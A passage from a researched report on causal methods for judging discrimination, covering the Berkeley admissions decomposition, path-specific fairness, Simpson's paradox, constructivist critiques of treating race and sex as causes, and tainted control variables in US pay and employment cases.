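Both rows add up to the raw gap of −14.2 points. They divide it differently because women's advantage varied between departments and was largest, at 20 points, in department A. That department received 31% of the men's applications but only 6% of the women's. It therefore adds 6.2 points to the direct effect when departments are weighted by the men's applications, and 1.2 points when they are weighted by the women's. The indirect effect changes to match, because moving applicants out of department A lowers their chance of admission more at the women's admission rate of 82% than at the men's rate of 62%.

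The two rows measure different things, and neither is more correct. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025) quotes a thought experiment by Pearl in which the women keep their preferred departments and change only the sex on their application forms. Under the assumptions above, the women's rate would have gone from 30.4% to 30.2%. This is the relevant comparison if women complain that committees treated them worse than men. The +7.1 figure is for the men, who would have done better if committees had treated them as women. It rests largely on the 108 women who applied to department A.

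The formula for bad discrimination described earlier, which put the gap at 3.6 points in women's favour, gives the midpoint of the two direct effects. This midpoint combines the answers to two different questions and does not correspond to any single change in how committees treat people.

### Deciding which paths are acceptable

The decomposition does not show which effects are unfair. In 2017, Niki Kilbertus and colleagues introduced two labels for variables to help make that judgment. A resolving variable is one that the protected attribute influences in a way people accept as non-discriminatory. If department is a resolving variable, the path from sex through department to admission is acceptable. They use "proxy" for a variable whose use people reject because it stands in for the protected attribute.

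Counterfactual fairness, which Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed in the same year, makes no such exceptions. It requires that a person would have received the same decision in a world where he or she belonged to another group, with all the consequences of that difference. Bhadane and colleagues show that at Berkeley this implies equal raw rates for men and women. Path-specific fairness, developed by Razieh Nabi and Ilya Shpitser and by Silvia Chiappa, relaxes the requirement by restricting only the effects along unacceptable paths. Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua (2022), in *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination*, give the general definition, which for a path π and the groups used here is

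```
effect along π  =  P( favourable, if π carries the value for women
                      and every other path carries the value for men )

                −  P( favourable, if every path carries the value for men )
```

A list of legitimate factors cannot always draw the distinctions that a diagram can. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, describe a college that considers applicants' test scores:

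```
race → opportunities → preparation → test score → decision

race → opportunities → test score → decision
```

On the upper path, unequal schooling leaves some applicants less prepared for college. On the lower path, better access to test coaching raises some applicants' scores without making them better prepared. A college might accept the upper path and reject the lower one, although both affect the same test score. Anyone using a list would have to accept or reject the score as a whole. The drawback of judging the paths separately is that someone must estimate how much of each score came from preparation and how much from coaching.

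Plečko and Bareinboim connect the labels to US law. Disparate treatment corresponds to the direct path. Disparate impact concerns the indirect and spurious paths, except those the institution can justify by business necessity, meaning that a factor matters to the work. In their 2023 paper, they mark each path with a 1 if business necessity covers it and a 0 if it doesn't. There must be no effect along paths marked 0. Marking every path 0 gives statistical parity, while marking every path 1 gives predictive parity, which requires that people with the same predicted outcome have the same actual success rate in every group. The two kinds of parity are normally incompatible, but on this account they are the ends of a scale, and most real cases belong between them.

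Plečko and Bareinboim require that, along any path marked 1, the effect on the prediction should equal the effect on the real outcome, a condition that earlier work on path-specific fairness lacked. A bank allowed to consider income could then not exaggerate how much income matters for repayment. The condition works only if the recorded outcome is sound. In the hospital programme described earlier, race affected the cost of care through access to treatment. A model that reproduced this effect exactly would meet the condition if somebody had marked the path as necessary.

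Knowing the separate effects can also help in choosing a remedy. Zhang and Bareinboim simulated decisions with a raw gap of 35 percentage points. Closing the direct path would have left a gap of 28 points, closing the indirect path 31, and closing the spurious path 12. They also use the decomposition to define when affirmative action is "narrowly tailored", a requirement in US constitutional law. On their definition, a direct preference for the disadvantaged group may be no larger than the gap that the other paths leave, because a larger preference would reverse the gap.

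The labels are still value judgements. Plečko and Bareinboim expect social consensus and the law to supply them, and write only that using department choice "might be deemed acceptable". *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) argues that Berkeley's results can still count as unfair because socialisation helped shape where women applied. Both positions are compatible with the same diagram and the same −14 points. The method helps people who disagree see that their dispute is about the path through department, not about how committees behaved.

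### Kruskal's objection

All of these calculations depend on the diagram. The statistician William Kruskal objected to the Berkeley analysis in an exchange with Peter Bickel, published in *Statistics and Public Policy*, a 1977 book edited by William Fairley and Frederick Mosteller. If an unrecorded factor affects both where people apply and whether they get in, department is a collider as well as a mediator, because sex and the unrecorded factor both influence it, and comparing men and women within departments can mislead. Kruskal's example of such a factor was an applicant's state of residence.

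A hypothetical college shows how serious the error can be. It receives applications from 400 men and 400 women, and half of each group live in the state. Each of its two departments admits 70% of resident men, 60% of resident women, 20% of non-resident men and 10% of non-resident women. Being a woman lowers an applicant's chance of admission by ten percentage points, whatever her department or residency.

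| | Residents admitted / applied | Non-residents admitted / applied | All admitted / applied | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First department, men | 14 / 20 | 16 / 80 | 30 / 100 | 30% |
| First department, women | 72 / 120 | 18 / 180 | 90 / 300 | 30% |
| Second department, men | 126 / 180 | 24 / 120 | 150 / 300 | 50% |
| Second department, women | 48 / 80 | 2 / 20 | 50 / 100 | 50% |
| College, men | 140 / 200 | 40 / 200 | 180 / 400 | 45% |
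| College, women | 120 / 200 | 20 / 200 | 140 / 400 | 35% |

An analyst who does not know where applicants live will find equal rates in both departments and conclude that the college is fair. But in each department a larger share of the women are residents, and this advantage exactly offsets the penalty. The pooled gap of ten points is the correct measure of the bias here, although the pooled gap at Berkeley was misleading. The first department also looks harder to enter than the second because it attracts fewer residents, even though both apply the same standards.

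Defenders of causal diagrams can reply that adding residence to the diagram, with arrows to department and admission, shows that holding department constant is not enough. If the college has records of residence, it can hold both factors constant and find the ten-point penalty everywhere. Pearl discusses Kruskal's objection and warns that conditioning on department may not always be appropriate. However, Bhadane and colleagues found that later papers using the Berkeley example mostly assume that there are no hidden common causes. They consider this assumption unrealistic and suggest that field-specific technical skills could also affect both choice of department and chance of admission.

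Bhadane and colleagues then asked what the Berkeley data can establish if such hidden factors may exist. If sex has no direct effect on admission, the following must be true for every department:

```
   the larger, among men and women, of  P(applied here and admitted | sex)
+  the larger, among men and women, of  P(applied here and rejected | sex)

≤  1
```

A sum above 1 would show a direct effect, provided the hidden factor does not also influence sex. A sum of 1 or less would not settle whether there is one. All six departments have sums well below 1, the highest being 0.32 in department C. To allow for chance, Bhadane and colleagues drew a million sets of probabilities in proportion to how well they fitted the data, and none gave a sum above 1. They conclude that the fairness of Berkeley's admissions is "undecidable" from these data.

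The test could not have given any other result at Berkeley, because applicants were spread over too many departments. Department C received 12% of the men's applications and 32% of the women's. Even if it had admitted every man and rejected every woman, the sum would have been only 0.44. Bhadane and colleagues also give limits on the size of a direct effect, but these are similarly wide. In department A, they run from a penalty of 84 percentage points for women to an advantage of 80.

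These limits allow for hidden factors of any strength, including ones that almost completely determine both where people apply and who gets in. State of residence or technical skill would probably have had a weaker influence. The question is therefore "undecidable" only in the sense that the counts prove nothing without further assumptions, and severe bias and even-handedness need not be equally likely.

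Equal admission rates would not prove fairness even if there were no hidden common causes. Bhadane and colleagues construct a case that amounts to tossing a coin for each applicant and admitting men on heads and women on tails. About half of each group is admitted, yet every applicant would have received the opposite decision as a member of the other sex. No comparison of rates could detect this dependence on sex, although few committees behave this way.

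### Why splitting the data is not a general rule

People often conclude from the Berkeley case that groups should always be compared within strata. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (Chang, 2026) uses this rule in a test of language models. In one scenario, a university's department A admits a lower share of its applicants than department B, but a higher share of both science and humanities applicants. The question is whether department A is less fair. The reference answer rejects this conclusion and recommends comparing applicants within "relevant strata".

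The model answer sensibly rejects a conclusion drawn from the pooled rates alone, but it does not account for how applicants ended up in the science or humanities group. If a department moved weaker applicants from one group to the other before deciding, the rates within each group would partly reflect the department's own conduct. At a college like the one Kruskal imagined, applying the rule would clear biased committees. Chang's test includes a label for cases that leave out essential information, and that label would arguably suit this scenario better.

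Pearl's rule is to choose the strata from the causal diagram. He and his colleagues have claimed that this can "fully resolve Simpson's Paradox", meaning that every reversal comes from some form of confounding. They use "confounding" broadly, so for a direct effect it includes both failing to hold a mediator constant and wrongly holding a collider constant. This usage may explain why Binkyte and colleagues describe Berkeley as a case of confounding, even though department would be a mediator under their own definitions.

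Dong, Cai and Zhao, in *Simpson's Paradox Beyond Confounding*, accept that Pearl's analysis covers many important cases but argue that some reversals have other causes. The simplest is chance. Suppose an employer randomly assigns ten men and ten women to two interviewers. The lenient interviewer happens to see eight men and passes six, and sees two women and passes both. The strict interviewer sees two men and passes neither, and sees eight women and passes two. Women pass at a higher rate with each interviewer, but overall 60% of the men pass and only 40% of the women. Sex did not influence who saw which interviewer, so a correct causal diagram has no arrow between the two, and the reversal can't be predicted from it. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that such accidents are unlikely in large samples.

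They argue that reversals can also arise when the supposed cause is a poorly chosen aggregate. For example, "minority applicant" may combine several groups that an employer treats differently, in which case its apparent effect depends on who applies.

Their remaining case, in which one individual affects another, matters more for admissions. The usual diagrams describe each applicant separately, but a place that goes to one person is not available to another. At Berkeley, the indirect effect of −14.3 points compares the men's actual admission rate with the rate they would have had if they had applied to departments in the same proportions as women. Department C would then have received applications from about 870 men instead of 325. At its actual admission rates for men and women, it would have admitted about 523 people instead of 322. Without more places, it would have had to lower those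 rates. The indirect effect therefore measures how much the pattern of applications contributed at existing admission rates, not what would have happened if men and women had applied to the same departments.

### The cost of requiring causal fairness

So far, this report has used the effects to measure past decisions. Some computer scientists also want to use them as rules for making new ones, and Nilforoshan and colleagues show that this can have perverse results. In their simulation, 100,000 people apply to the college described above, and the college sees only each applicant's race and test score. One racial group has had fewer educational opportunities and so has lower scores on average. The people choosing the admissions policy all want more of their students to graduate, and they value diversity to different degrees.

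For each definition of causal fairness that they tested, Nilforoshan and colleagues found the best policy that satisfied it. In every case, another policy would have produced both more graduates and a more diverse class, and all the decision-makers would have preferred it. Economists call a policy Pareto dominated when there is an alternative that nobody considers worse and somebody considers better. The researchers prove that for almost every possible distribution of applicants, the best policy under most of the definitions, including path-specific fairness, is Pareto dominated in this way.

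Suppose the simulated college applies path-specific fairness only to the path through test coaching, requiring the effect along that path to average zero among applicants with the same race and score. The only policy that satisfies this rule is a lottery that gives every applicant the same chance of admission.

If the highest chance of admission is 80%, the rule requires applicants with that chance to also average 80% over all the scores they might have had if their race had been different along the path. None of those chances can be above 80%, so all of them must be exactly 80%. If every score is possible, then everyone in the other group has an 80% chance. For any remaining applicant, the average over the other group's scores is also 80%, so their own chance must be 80% too, whatever their score. If the college also knew applicants' ages, and age were unrelated to race, it could select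 by age but still not by test score.

Whether the rule leads to a lottery depends on how it defines similar applicants and on how race affects scores. If changing race would shift everyone's score by the same number of points, the college could satisfy the rule with separate cut-off scores that differ by that amount. Nilforoshan and colleagues think such uniform effects are rare. Nabi and Shpitser, among others, use versions of the rule that average over broader groups than people with the same race and score. These versions do not lead to the lottery, but Nilforoshan and colleagues show that the resulting policies are typically still dominated.

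Auditors can still use path effects to investigate past decisions. They can estimate how committees treated women at Berkeley, for example, without requiring any future policy to make a particular effect zero. For model design, *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (2024) agrees that fairness and usefulness are almost always in tension when seen causally. It calculates how much accuracy a model loses from closing each path and how much the gap between groups shrinks, so a designer can close the paths that shrink the gap most relative to the accuracy lost.

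That is only a partial answer, since the simulated college loses diversity as well as graduates. A supporter of path-specific fairness could still say that applicants have a right not to lose places because others could afford coaching, whatever the totals. The theorem cannot refute this claim, because it assumes decision-makers who give no weight to such a right. But anyone who defends the rule as a way of helping the disadvantaged group must explain why that group should accept fewer places. Some colleges also cannot use the alternatives, because the policies that no other policy dominates generally set a separate cut-off for each racial group, and these colleges are not allowed to consider race.

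## The case that race and sex cannot be separated from what they shape

Splitting Berkeley's gap into direct and indirect effects treats an applicant's sex and choice of department as separate things, the first influencing the second. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, rejects this separation for race, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, reject it for sex. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that being a woman consists partly of social positions and expectations, such as the expectation that women suit the humanities better than mathematics. If so, the pattern of women's applications is part of sex as a social category, and holding department constant removes part of what the analyst set out to study.

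### Parts and effects

A cause and its effect exist independently of each other, and the cause comes first. A constitutive relation connects a thing with what makes it the kind of thing it is. In the northern hemisphere, August falls in summer by definition, so it does not cause summer.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's main illustration is Catholicism. A causal diagram might show an arrow from being Catholic to attending Sunday Mass, or the reverse. They consider both wrong, because Mass is part of what Catholicism is. An individual Catholic can stay at home on Sundays, but if all Catholics gave up Mass and went to synagogue on Saturdays, "Catholic" would no longer mean what it does now, and nobody could assume that employers would still treat Catholics the same way.

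The usual diagram of Berkeley's admissions stands for two equations:

```
department  =  f( sex )
admission   =  g( sex, department )
```

To calculate the direct effect of sex, an analyst changes sex in the second equation and leaves department as it was. This requires modularity, meaning that a change to one equation leaves the other intact. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann deny that these equations are modular. If men and women applied to mathematics in equal numbers, f would be different, but being a woman who applies to mathematics would also mean something different, and committees would respond to her differently as a result. The direct effect in g would then be the effect of a different social category from the one in the records.

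Some women did apply to Berkeley's male-dominated departments, so comparing them with the men who applied there does not require anyone to imagine another society. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that individuals can depart from the pattern, but argue that mathematics remains "a male-y thing" whoever applies, so the comparison does not isolate sex from department. They therefore reject the assumption that the gap within departments measures discrimination and the rest of the 14-point gap does not.

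They also argue that the direct effect of race or sex is objectionable because of the social patterns that analysts remove as indirect effects. Suppose an admissions officer rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This is irrational and unkind, but it is not the kind of wrong that discrimination law exists to prevent, because attached earlobes have no social significance. If schools steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics, rejecting them would start to resemble sex discrimination.

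The earlobe example explains well why some traits need legal protection and others don't. It doesn't show that the patterns are parts of the trait, since a law could protect people with attached earlobes because of what having them leads to. To show that the patterns are parts of the trait, the critics need a strong theory of social construction. Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, distinguish "thin" theories, on which only appearance and ancestry determine a person's race, from "thick" ones, on which social facts such as housing and employment also help to determine it. Someone with a thin theory can agree that society gives race its importance and still call a person's address an effect of race. The question is far from settled, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on race, scholars disagree even about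 whether race is conceivable without a racial hierarchy.

### The older objection about manipulation

The statistician Paul Holland objected in 1986 to calling race a cause. In an experiment, a cause is something a researcher could give to a person or withhold, such as a drug. Holland argued that a person's attributes, such as race, do not qualify, because changing one would turn the person into somebody else. The slogan for this position is "no causation without manipulation".

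Kohler-Hausmann regards Holland's difficulty as a practical one with practical solutions. Researchers can send employers identical résumés under different names, or change how a person looks, as the comedian Eddie Murphy did in a 1984 television sketch when he made himself up as a white man to see how New Yorkers would treat him. She objects instead that such methods change only the signs of race. To call the result the effect of race alone, researchers have to assume that race is nothing more than those signs.

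Holland's objection has well-known answers. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, points out that ethics boards would never let researchers make people smoke, yet it is clear what such an experiment would involve. With race, the problem is often that there are too many possible experiments. A researcher could change a person's appearance, an employer's belief about the person, or the society in which the person lives, and each change would have different effects. The philosopher Alexandre Marcellesi imagined altering a fetus's genes to change the child's race. That child would lead a different life and might never apply for the same job, so the experiment would reveal little about whether the employer discriminated.

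Some experiments are much easier to specify. *Inferential challenges when assessing racial/ethnic health disparities in environmental research* mentions studies that randomly assign a race to fictitious patients and observe how clinicians diagnose or treat them. Other researchers have proposed treating the decision-maker's perception of race as the cause. Kohler-Hausmann's objection applies to this proposal too, because if race is a complex social category, perceptions of it are equally complex.

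### A direct effect that depends on the drawing

*Direct Effects* (2020), an essay by Hu in Phenomenal World, adds the more technical criticism that the size of a direct effect depends on which variables the analyst includes. Suppose that black workers earn $6 an hour less than white workers, $4 because they work in worse-paid parts of the labour market and $2 because they earn less within each part. An analyst who draws a single arrow from race to wages will report a direct effect of $6. One who adds a variable for position in the labour market will report a direct effect of $2. The two analysts can agree about every fact and differ only over whether to treat the divided labour market as a background condition, as people usually treat oxygen when they say that striking a match caused a fire.

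Holding each further mediator constant can shrink the direct effect until none remains. According to the essay, opposing experts in discrimination cases mostly agree on how to do the calculations and disagree about which factors to hold constant. Their dispute is about which differences between people can justify treating them differently, although they present it as a dispute about statistics.

Defenders of causal diagrams could accept this argument, since they already require analysts to state which mediators they use and which paths they consider unfair. But it counts against reporting the direct effect of race as if there were only one. At Berkeley, a direct effect of sex close to zero means only that little of the effect remains after accounting for one mediator, department.

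### Gaps that would remain

In a regression, the coefficient for race is the gap between groups after adjustment for other factors, such as childhood family and neighbourhood income. In 2014, the epidemiologists Tyler VanderWeele and Whitney Robinson proposed interpreting this coefficient as the gap that would remain if those factors had the same distribution in both groups. This interpretation involves a hypothetical change to income, which governments can influence, rather than to anyone's race.

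At Berkeley, the corresponding figure is a 7.1-point lead for women in admission rates across the six largest departments, calculated as if both sexes had the men's mix of applications. Kruskal's objection about unrecorded factors also applies to this estimate.

This interpretation indicates how much a gap might shrink if one inequality disappeared. It does not treat the result as an effect of race or sex, or show whether the inequality or the remaining gap is discriminatory. It also avoids an ambiguity in how the coefficient for race is usually read. *Relative Roles of Race Versus Socioeconomic Position in Studies of Health Inequalities* explains that if socioeconomic position is a confounder, the coefficient is the effect of race without that confounding, and if it is a mediator, the coefficient is the direct effect. Which of these applies can depend on when researchers measured socioeconomic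 position. A family's position at a child's birth may be a confounder, while an adult's own position may be a mediator because it follows a lifetime of being treated as a member of a race.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also reject the imagined world of equal incomes. The Phenomenal World essay challenges the assumption that police would treat black people in the same way in a country where black and white people were equally wealthy, or that being black would mean the same thing there. This objection is stronger for larger changes. Helping a few thousand families would hardly alter what people associate with race, but equalising incomes nationwide might. VanderWeele and Robinson's figure is therefore a more reliable guide to the effects of a small programme than to those of a nationwide change.

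### Changing the signal instead of the race

Weinberger defends causal tests of discrimination by describing more exactly what they manipulate. In a well-known experiment, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers résumés with randomly assigned names. Those with typically white names received 50% more callbacks. The experimenters changed a signal of race:

```
category  →  signal  →  outcome

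race      →  name    →  callback
```

A signal manipulation changes a signal, such as an applicant's name, to what it would have been if the applicant had belonged to the other group. The applicant's race stays the same, and the name matters only because employers take it as evidence of race. Bertrand and Mullainathan therefore surveyed people about names and left out Maurice and Jerome, because respondents did not recognise that these names are more common among black Americans. Weinberger also analyses comparisons of daytime and night-time traffic stops in terms of signal manipulation.

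Weinberger uses Kohler-Hausmann's example against her. She imagines an island where Royals wear purple capes and carry sticks, and everyone else steps off the pavement to let them pass. An anthropologist who studied only the effect of capes would miss the hierarchy that gives capes their meaning. Weinberger agrees, but says that putting a cape on a commoner is still a good way to find out whether pedestrians defer to Royals. A status can be socially created and still be distinct from the signs that mark it. A painting's authenticity is valuable only because of social conventions, yet a dealer can test its effect on price by describing an original as a forgery.

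The reply is convincing for résumés. Mossé and colleagues cite evidence, which Hu reviewed in 2024, that a racially distinctive name also changes how people interpret an applicant's university, home town and experience. This undermines the claim that two résumés with different names are otherwise identical to the reader, but not the finding of unequal treatment, because the difference in callbacks includes any effect of this reinterpretation.

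Weinberger concedes that the method becomes less useful as encounters become more complex. After the first US presidential debate of 2016, academics staged a play in which a man repeated Hillary Clinton's words and gestures and a woman repeated Donald Trump's. Many spectators reacted more negatively to the man than they had to Clinton, and some asked why he smiled so much. But people interpret a smile differently in a man and a woman, so the reaction doesn't establish that viewers of the real debate were unbiased against Clinton. If the actor should have smiled less, other gestures may have needed changing too. Weinberger accepts that the question of what effect sex had has no clear answer when there is no obvious limit to the signals that would need changing.

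He also accepts that the choice of what to hold constant can be moral and social. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the US Supreme Court ruled that firing a man for being gay is sex discrimination. The majority compared him with a woman attracted to men, whom the employer would have kept. The dissenting justices compared him with a woman attracted to women, whom the employer would also have fired. Both sides changed only the employee's sex, but the majority held constant which sex he was attracted to, while the dissenters held constant that he was gay. More evidence about the employer could not have settled which comparison was right.

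Weinberger acknowledges that signal manipulation cannot separate race from class either. He also notes that his account suggests that an employer who rejects a white applicant in the mistaken belief that the applicant is black has not racially discriminated against him. Singh and Wodak (2024), in *Does Race Best Explain Racial Discrimination?*, argue that such cases need the same explanation as those in which the employer is right about the applicant's race. If so, the victim's actual race cannot be the best explanation in either kind of case.

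### Putting the moral judgement in the definition

Traag and Waltman (2024), in *Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness*, define bias as a direct causal effect that is unjustified, and disparity as a direct or indirect causal effect that includes a bias. Whether an effect is justified is an ethical question that cannot be answered from data. In their example, a researcher's gender unjustifiably affects how much she publishes, and universities justifiably promote people who publish more. This creates a gender bias in publishing and a gender disparity, but not a gender bias, in promotion. The disparity makes the outcome unfair even though each university follows an acceptable rule.

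If Berkeley's committees were even-handed but schools had unfairly steered girls away from mathematics, its admissions would likewise show a gender disparity without a gender bias. In *Griggs v. Duke Power*, where the employer required a diploma that the work did not need, Traag and Waltman find a diploma bias and a racial disparity, but no racial bias in hiring.

These definitions partly answer Hu's criticism about wages. Adding the labour market to the diagram may move the bias from wages to people's position in that market, but if people judge the link between race and position unjustified, there is a racial disparity in wages either way. The size of the direct effect still depends on the diagram.

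The deeper objection remains because each path still starts with race or gender as a separate variable. Traag and Waltman say they have no definitive answer to Kohler-Hausmann's question of what else, such as clothes, hair or jewellery, should change when one imagines a man as a woman. They add that the same problem arises outside the study of people. Nobody can make a scientific paper more interdisciplinary without also changing its topic, style or analysis, yet researchers still study whether interdisciplinary papers are cited less.

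### Race as a summary of its parts

Mossé and colleagues object that Weinberger's reply works only if names, universities and social positions are all signals of race and not parts of it, which amounts to rejecting the thick theory. Their own solution allows these features to be parts of race and still treats race as a cause. They compare it to a bird that pecks at anything red, so that both crimson and scarlet objects make it peck. Drawing an arrow from red to crimson would be a mistake, because crimson is a way of being red. Colours and shades belong in separate diagrams, with a rule that assigns each shade to a colour. Similarly, race can appear in one diagram and names, ancestry and schooling in another.

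This removes the logical problem of treating a whole as the cause of its parts, but it imposes a demanding condition. Different detailed changes that amount to the same change of race must have about the same effect. Replacing "Greg" with "Jamal" on a résumé changes the applicant's likely race, and so does replacing Harvard with Howard, a historically black university, but employers may react differently to the two changes. Mossé and colleagues write that it is an open question whether any plausible definition of race meets the condition across many settings. They also concede that researchers need a moral argument for comparing one set of people and not another. In the Berkeley case, an analyst using their method could count department as part of sex, but the method would not determine whether to hold department constant.

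They also distinguish two questions that the critics' argument tends to combine. One is whether a person would have fared better as a member of another group. The other is whether she would have fared better if being in her own group had meant something different, for example if nobody had ever expected women to avoid mathematics. Both questions are causal, so on this account Hu and Kohler-Hausmann have identified a neglected kind of causal claim rather than an alternative to causal claims.

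### What an analyst would do instead

Kohler-Hausmann defines discrimination as acting on, or reproducing, an aspect of a social category in a morally objectionable way. An analyst therefore needs both an account of the meanings and practices that make up the category and a moral theory of what is fair given those facts. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann propose drawing that account of the category as a constitutive diagram, which would show how social arrangements make a group what it is. People could then debate which of those arrangements an institution may rely on.

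Statistics would still be useful on this view. Kohler-Hausmann accepts that résumé experiments can provide evidence of discrimination, but only because most people believe that applicants with the same credentials deserve the same treatment. The Phenomenal World essay argues that if an experiment found that Katies get more callbacks than Claires, nobody would conclude that employers discriminate against Claires, because Claires are not a social group. The essay also warns that passing a résumé test is a low standard, since unequal treatment can take many other forms.

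For Berkeley, such an analyst might begin with how girls' schooling, mathematics requirements and the funding of different fields made some subjects male and others female. She would then argue about what a university owes its applicants in those circumstances. Equal admission rates within departments would help her judge whether committees marked women down, but she would still examine the other 14 points. Those points would not automatically count against the university. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say explicitly that a practice can act on sex without being wrongful.

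Hu has since applied the argument to algorithms in *What is “Race” in Algorithmic Discrimination on the Basis of Race?* (2024), which considers when a decision based on a factor correlated with race is a decision based on race. Hu's 2022 talk of the same title proposed answering this question with a constructivist theory of race. On a thick theory, living in a segregated neighbourhood may be part of what it is to be black in the United States. A lender whose algorithm penalises certain ZIP codes could then be deciding on the basis of race even if race is not an input. Kohler-Hausmann likewise denies that lawyers can separate disparate treatment from disparate impact by asking whether race itself, or only something correlated with it, caused a decision.

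The proposal's weakness is that Kohler-Hausmann deliberately supplies neither the account of race nor the moral theory it relies on, so two analysts who disagree about either may reach opposite verdicts on the same records. Analysts who use causal diagrams can also reach opposite verdicts, but a diagram produces an estimate that others can check. Weinberger adds that anti-discrimination law has to distinguish an employer who rejects someone because of race from one who simply dislikes the applicant, and that it is hard to see how a court could do this without asking what would have happened to an applicant of another race.

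Choosing a remedy also requires some separation of sex from what it shapes. If Berkeley's committees had marked women down, the university could have changed how they assessed applications, but that would have achieved little if the cause lay in mathematics requirements or the number of places. Comparing admission rates within departments helps distinguish these cases, even for someone who regards the choice of department as part of what it is to be a woman.

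## Is the factor held constant itself a product of unfair treatment?

The five views conflict on whether to hold factors such as diplomas, job grades and home addresses constant, partly because they treat the history of these factors differently. Holding such a factor constant can hide past unfairness, as defenders of raw rates argue. But if the factor did not result from unfair treatment, leaving it out means blaming an institution for a difference it did not create.

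### The diploma at Duke Power

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971) concerned a power station in North Carolina with 95 employees, 14 of them black. Until 1965, the company employed black workers only in its Labor Department, where the best-paid jobs paid less than the worst-paid jobs in the other four departments. It had required a high-school diploma for most of those departments since 1955. When it stopped confining black workers to Labor, it began to require a diploma for transfers out of Labor too. It also introduced two aptitude tests for new employees on the day the Civil Rights Act's employment provisions took effect.

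In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in North Carolina had completed high school, compared with 12% of black men. A company that hired every man with a diploma and nobody without one would hire 34% of white men and 12% of black men, an impact ratio of 0.35. But an analyst who held the diploma constant would find no gap, because black and white men with the same diploma status would be hired at the same rate.

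This is the included-variable bias that Ayres described. In a passage that Jung and colleagues quote, he adds that a smaller gap after controlling for education would be consistent with the diploma rule having excluded black applicants.

The Supreme Court noted that the black employees had received an inferior education in segregated schools. It also found no evidence that the jobs required a diploma. White employees hired before the rule continued to perform well without a diploma, and white non-graduates won promotions almost in proportion to their share of the white workforce. The company had adopted its requirements without studying whether they predicted job performance.

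The court ruled against Duke Power because its diploma rule was unrelated to the job. The court also said that the law does not require an employer to hire people simply because they have suffered discrimination. A requirement that measured ability to do the work could therefore have been lawful, even if segregated schools had made it harder for black workers to meet. The diploma rule was both a product of unfair treatment and irrelevant to the work, but a factor can have either property without the other.

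The lower courts had found no discriminatory purpose behind the rule, and the company paid two-thirds of the tuition for employees who went back to finish high school. A control can also hide deliberate discrimination, as with redlining, the historical practice of denying mortgages and federal loan insurance to borrowers from minority neighbourhoods. Jung and colleagues point out that an analyst who controlled for neighbourhood would find no evidence of racial discrimination, even though neighbourhood was the means of discriminating. Refusing credit can also lower a neighbourhood's property values, which then look like an independent reason to refuse the next loan.

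Ayres later applied the argument to traffic stops in Los Angeles. According to the Harvard Law Record's *Ayres uncovers hidden bias in racial stats*, he found that the police department's analysis held some factors constant without a plausible justification, and so considerably understated the impact on minorities.

### Rank in university pay cases

Specialists in pay discrimination call a factor "tainted" if discrimination may have influenced it. The usual example is academic rank. Consider an invented college that pays every full professor $120,000 and every assistant professor $80,000:

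| | Men | Women | Women, if promotions had been fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who are full professors | 60% | 30% | 45% |
| Average pay | $104,000 | $92,000 | $98,000 |

Men and women of the same rank earn the same, so holding rank constant reduces the $12,000 pay gap to zero. In this example, unfair promotion decisions account for $6,000 of the gap, and differences that the college can defend account for the rest. Neither the raw gap nor the adjusted one measures the discrimination correctly, so an analyst has to study promotions to find the $6,000.

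CAUT, the Canadian university teachers' association, acknowledges that tainted variables can hide a gap in this way, but reports Dean and Clifton's argument for including rank. If rank affects pay and the analyst omits it, the result suggests that the college should raise women's salaries, when it may instead need to change its promotion decisions. At the invented college, a pay rise for every woman would overpay some and leave others in the wrong rank. This is a good reason to report the pay gap both with and without adjusting for rank, but a zero gap within ranks would still not prove that pay is fair.

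The choice of which factors to hold constant often determines the result in court. In a dispute over pay at the University of Minnesota, the two sides analysed the same database and reached different results. The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, found that this was because they disagreed about the relevance of variables such as rank, retention, length of service and market forces. In *Craik v. Minnesota State University Board*, women on the faculty challenged the assignment of rank as well as pay.

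US courts generally expect plaintiffs to provide evidence that a control variable is tainted. In *Ottaviani v. State University of New York at New Paltz* (1989), another appeals court let the college control for rank because the evidence did not show that it had discriminated in assigning ranks. Plaintiffs who leave rank out risk having their statistics rejected for omitting a relevant control. The National Academies' *Measuring Racial Discrimination* (2004) lists a lack of relevant controls among the main reasons judges gave for not relying on statistics.

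*Bazemore v. Friday*, a 1986 Supreme Court decision, helped plaintiffs in two ways. North Carolina's agricultural extension service had merged its separate white and black branches after the Civil Rights Act, but pay differences persisted. *Sobel v. Yeshiva University*, decided in the Southern District of New York in 1987, summarises *Bazemore* as holding that an employer whose pay discrimination began before the law applied was not excused for continuing it afterwards. An employer therefore cannot defend a current pay gap merely by pointing to an earlier salary that discrimination had lowered. *Bazemore* also held that a regression can count as evidence without including every conceivable variable.

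Leaving out legitimate factors can also distort a comparison. Virginia Commonwealth University gave raises only to women after a regression suggested that they were underpaid. The study left out merit, which the university considered too hard to quantify, and used rank and experience as indirect measures of performance. A judge who partly agreed with the ruling in *Smith v. Virginia Commonwealth University* objected that the university had always based salaries on merit. The study also left out previous service as an administrator, although administrators kept their higher pay when they returned to teaching.

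In a 2018 directive, quoted in Trusaic's *Pay Equity Deep Dive Part III*, the federal contractor-compliance office said it would test every variable in a pay regression for neutrality and omit any that discrimination had tainted. The office policed race and sex discrimination under Executive Order 11246, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, so the directive no longer has that basis.

### Age and disability spending in California

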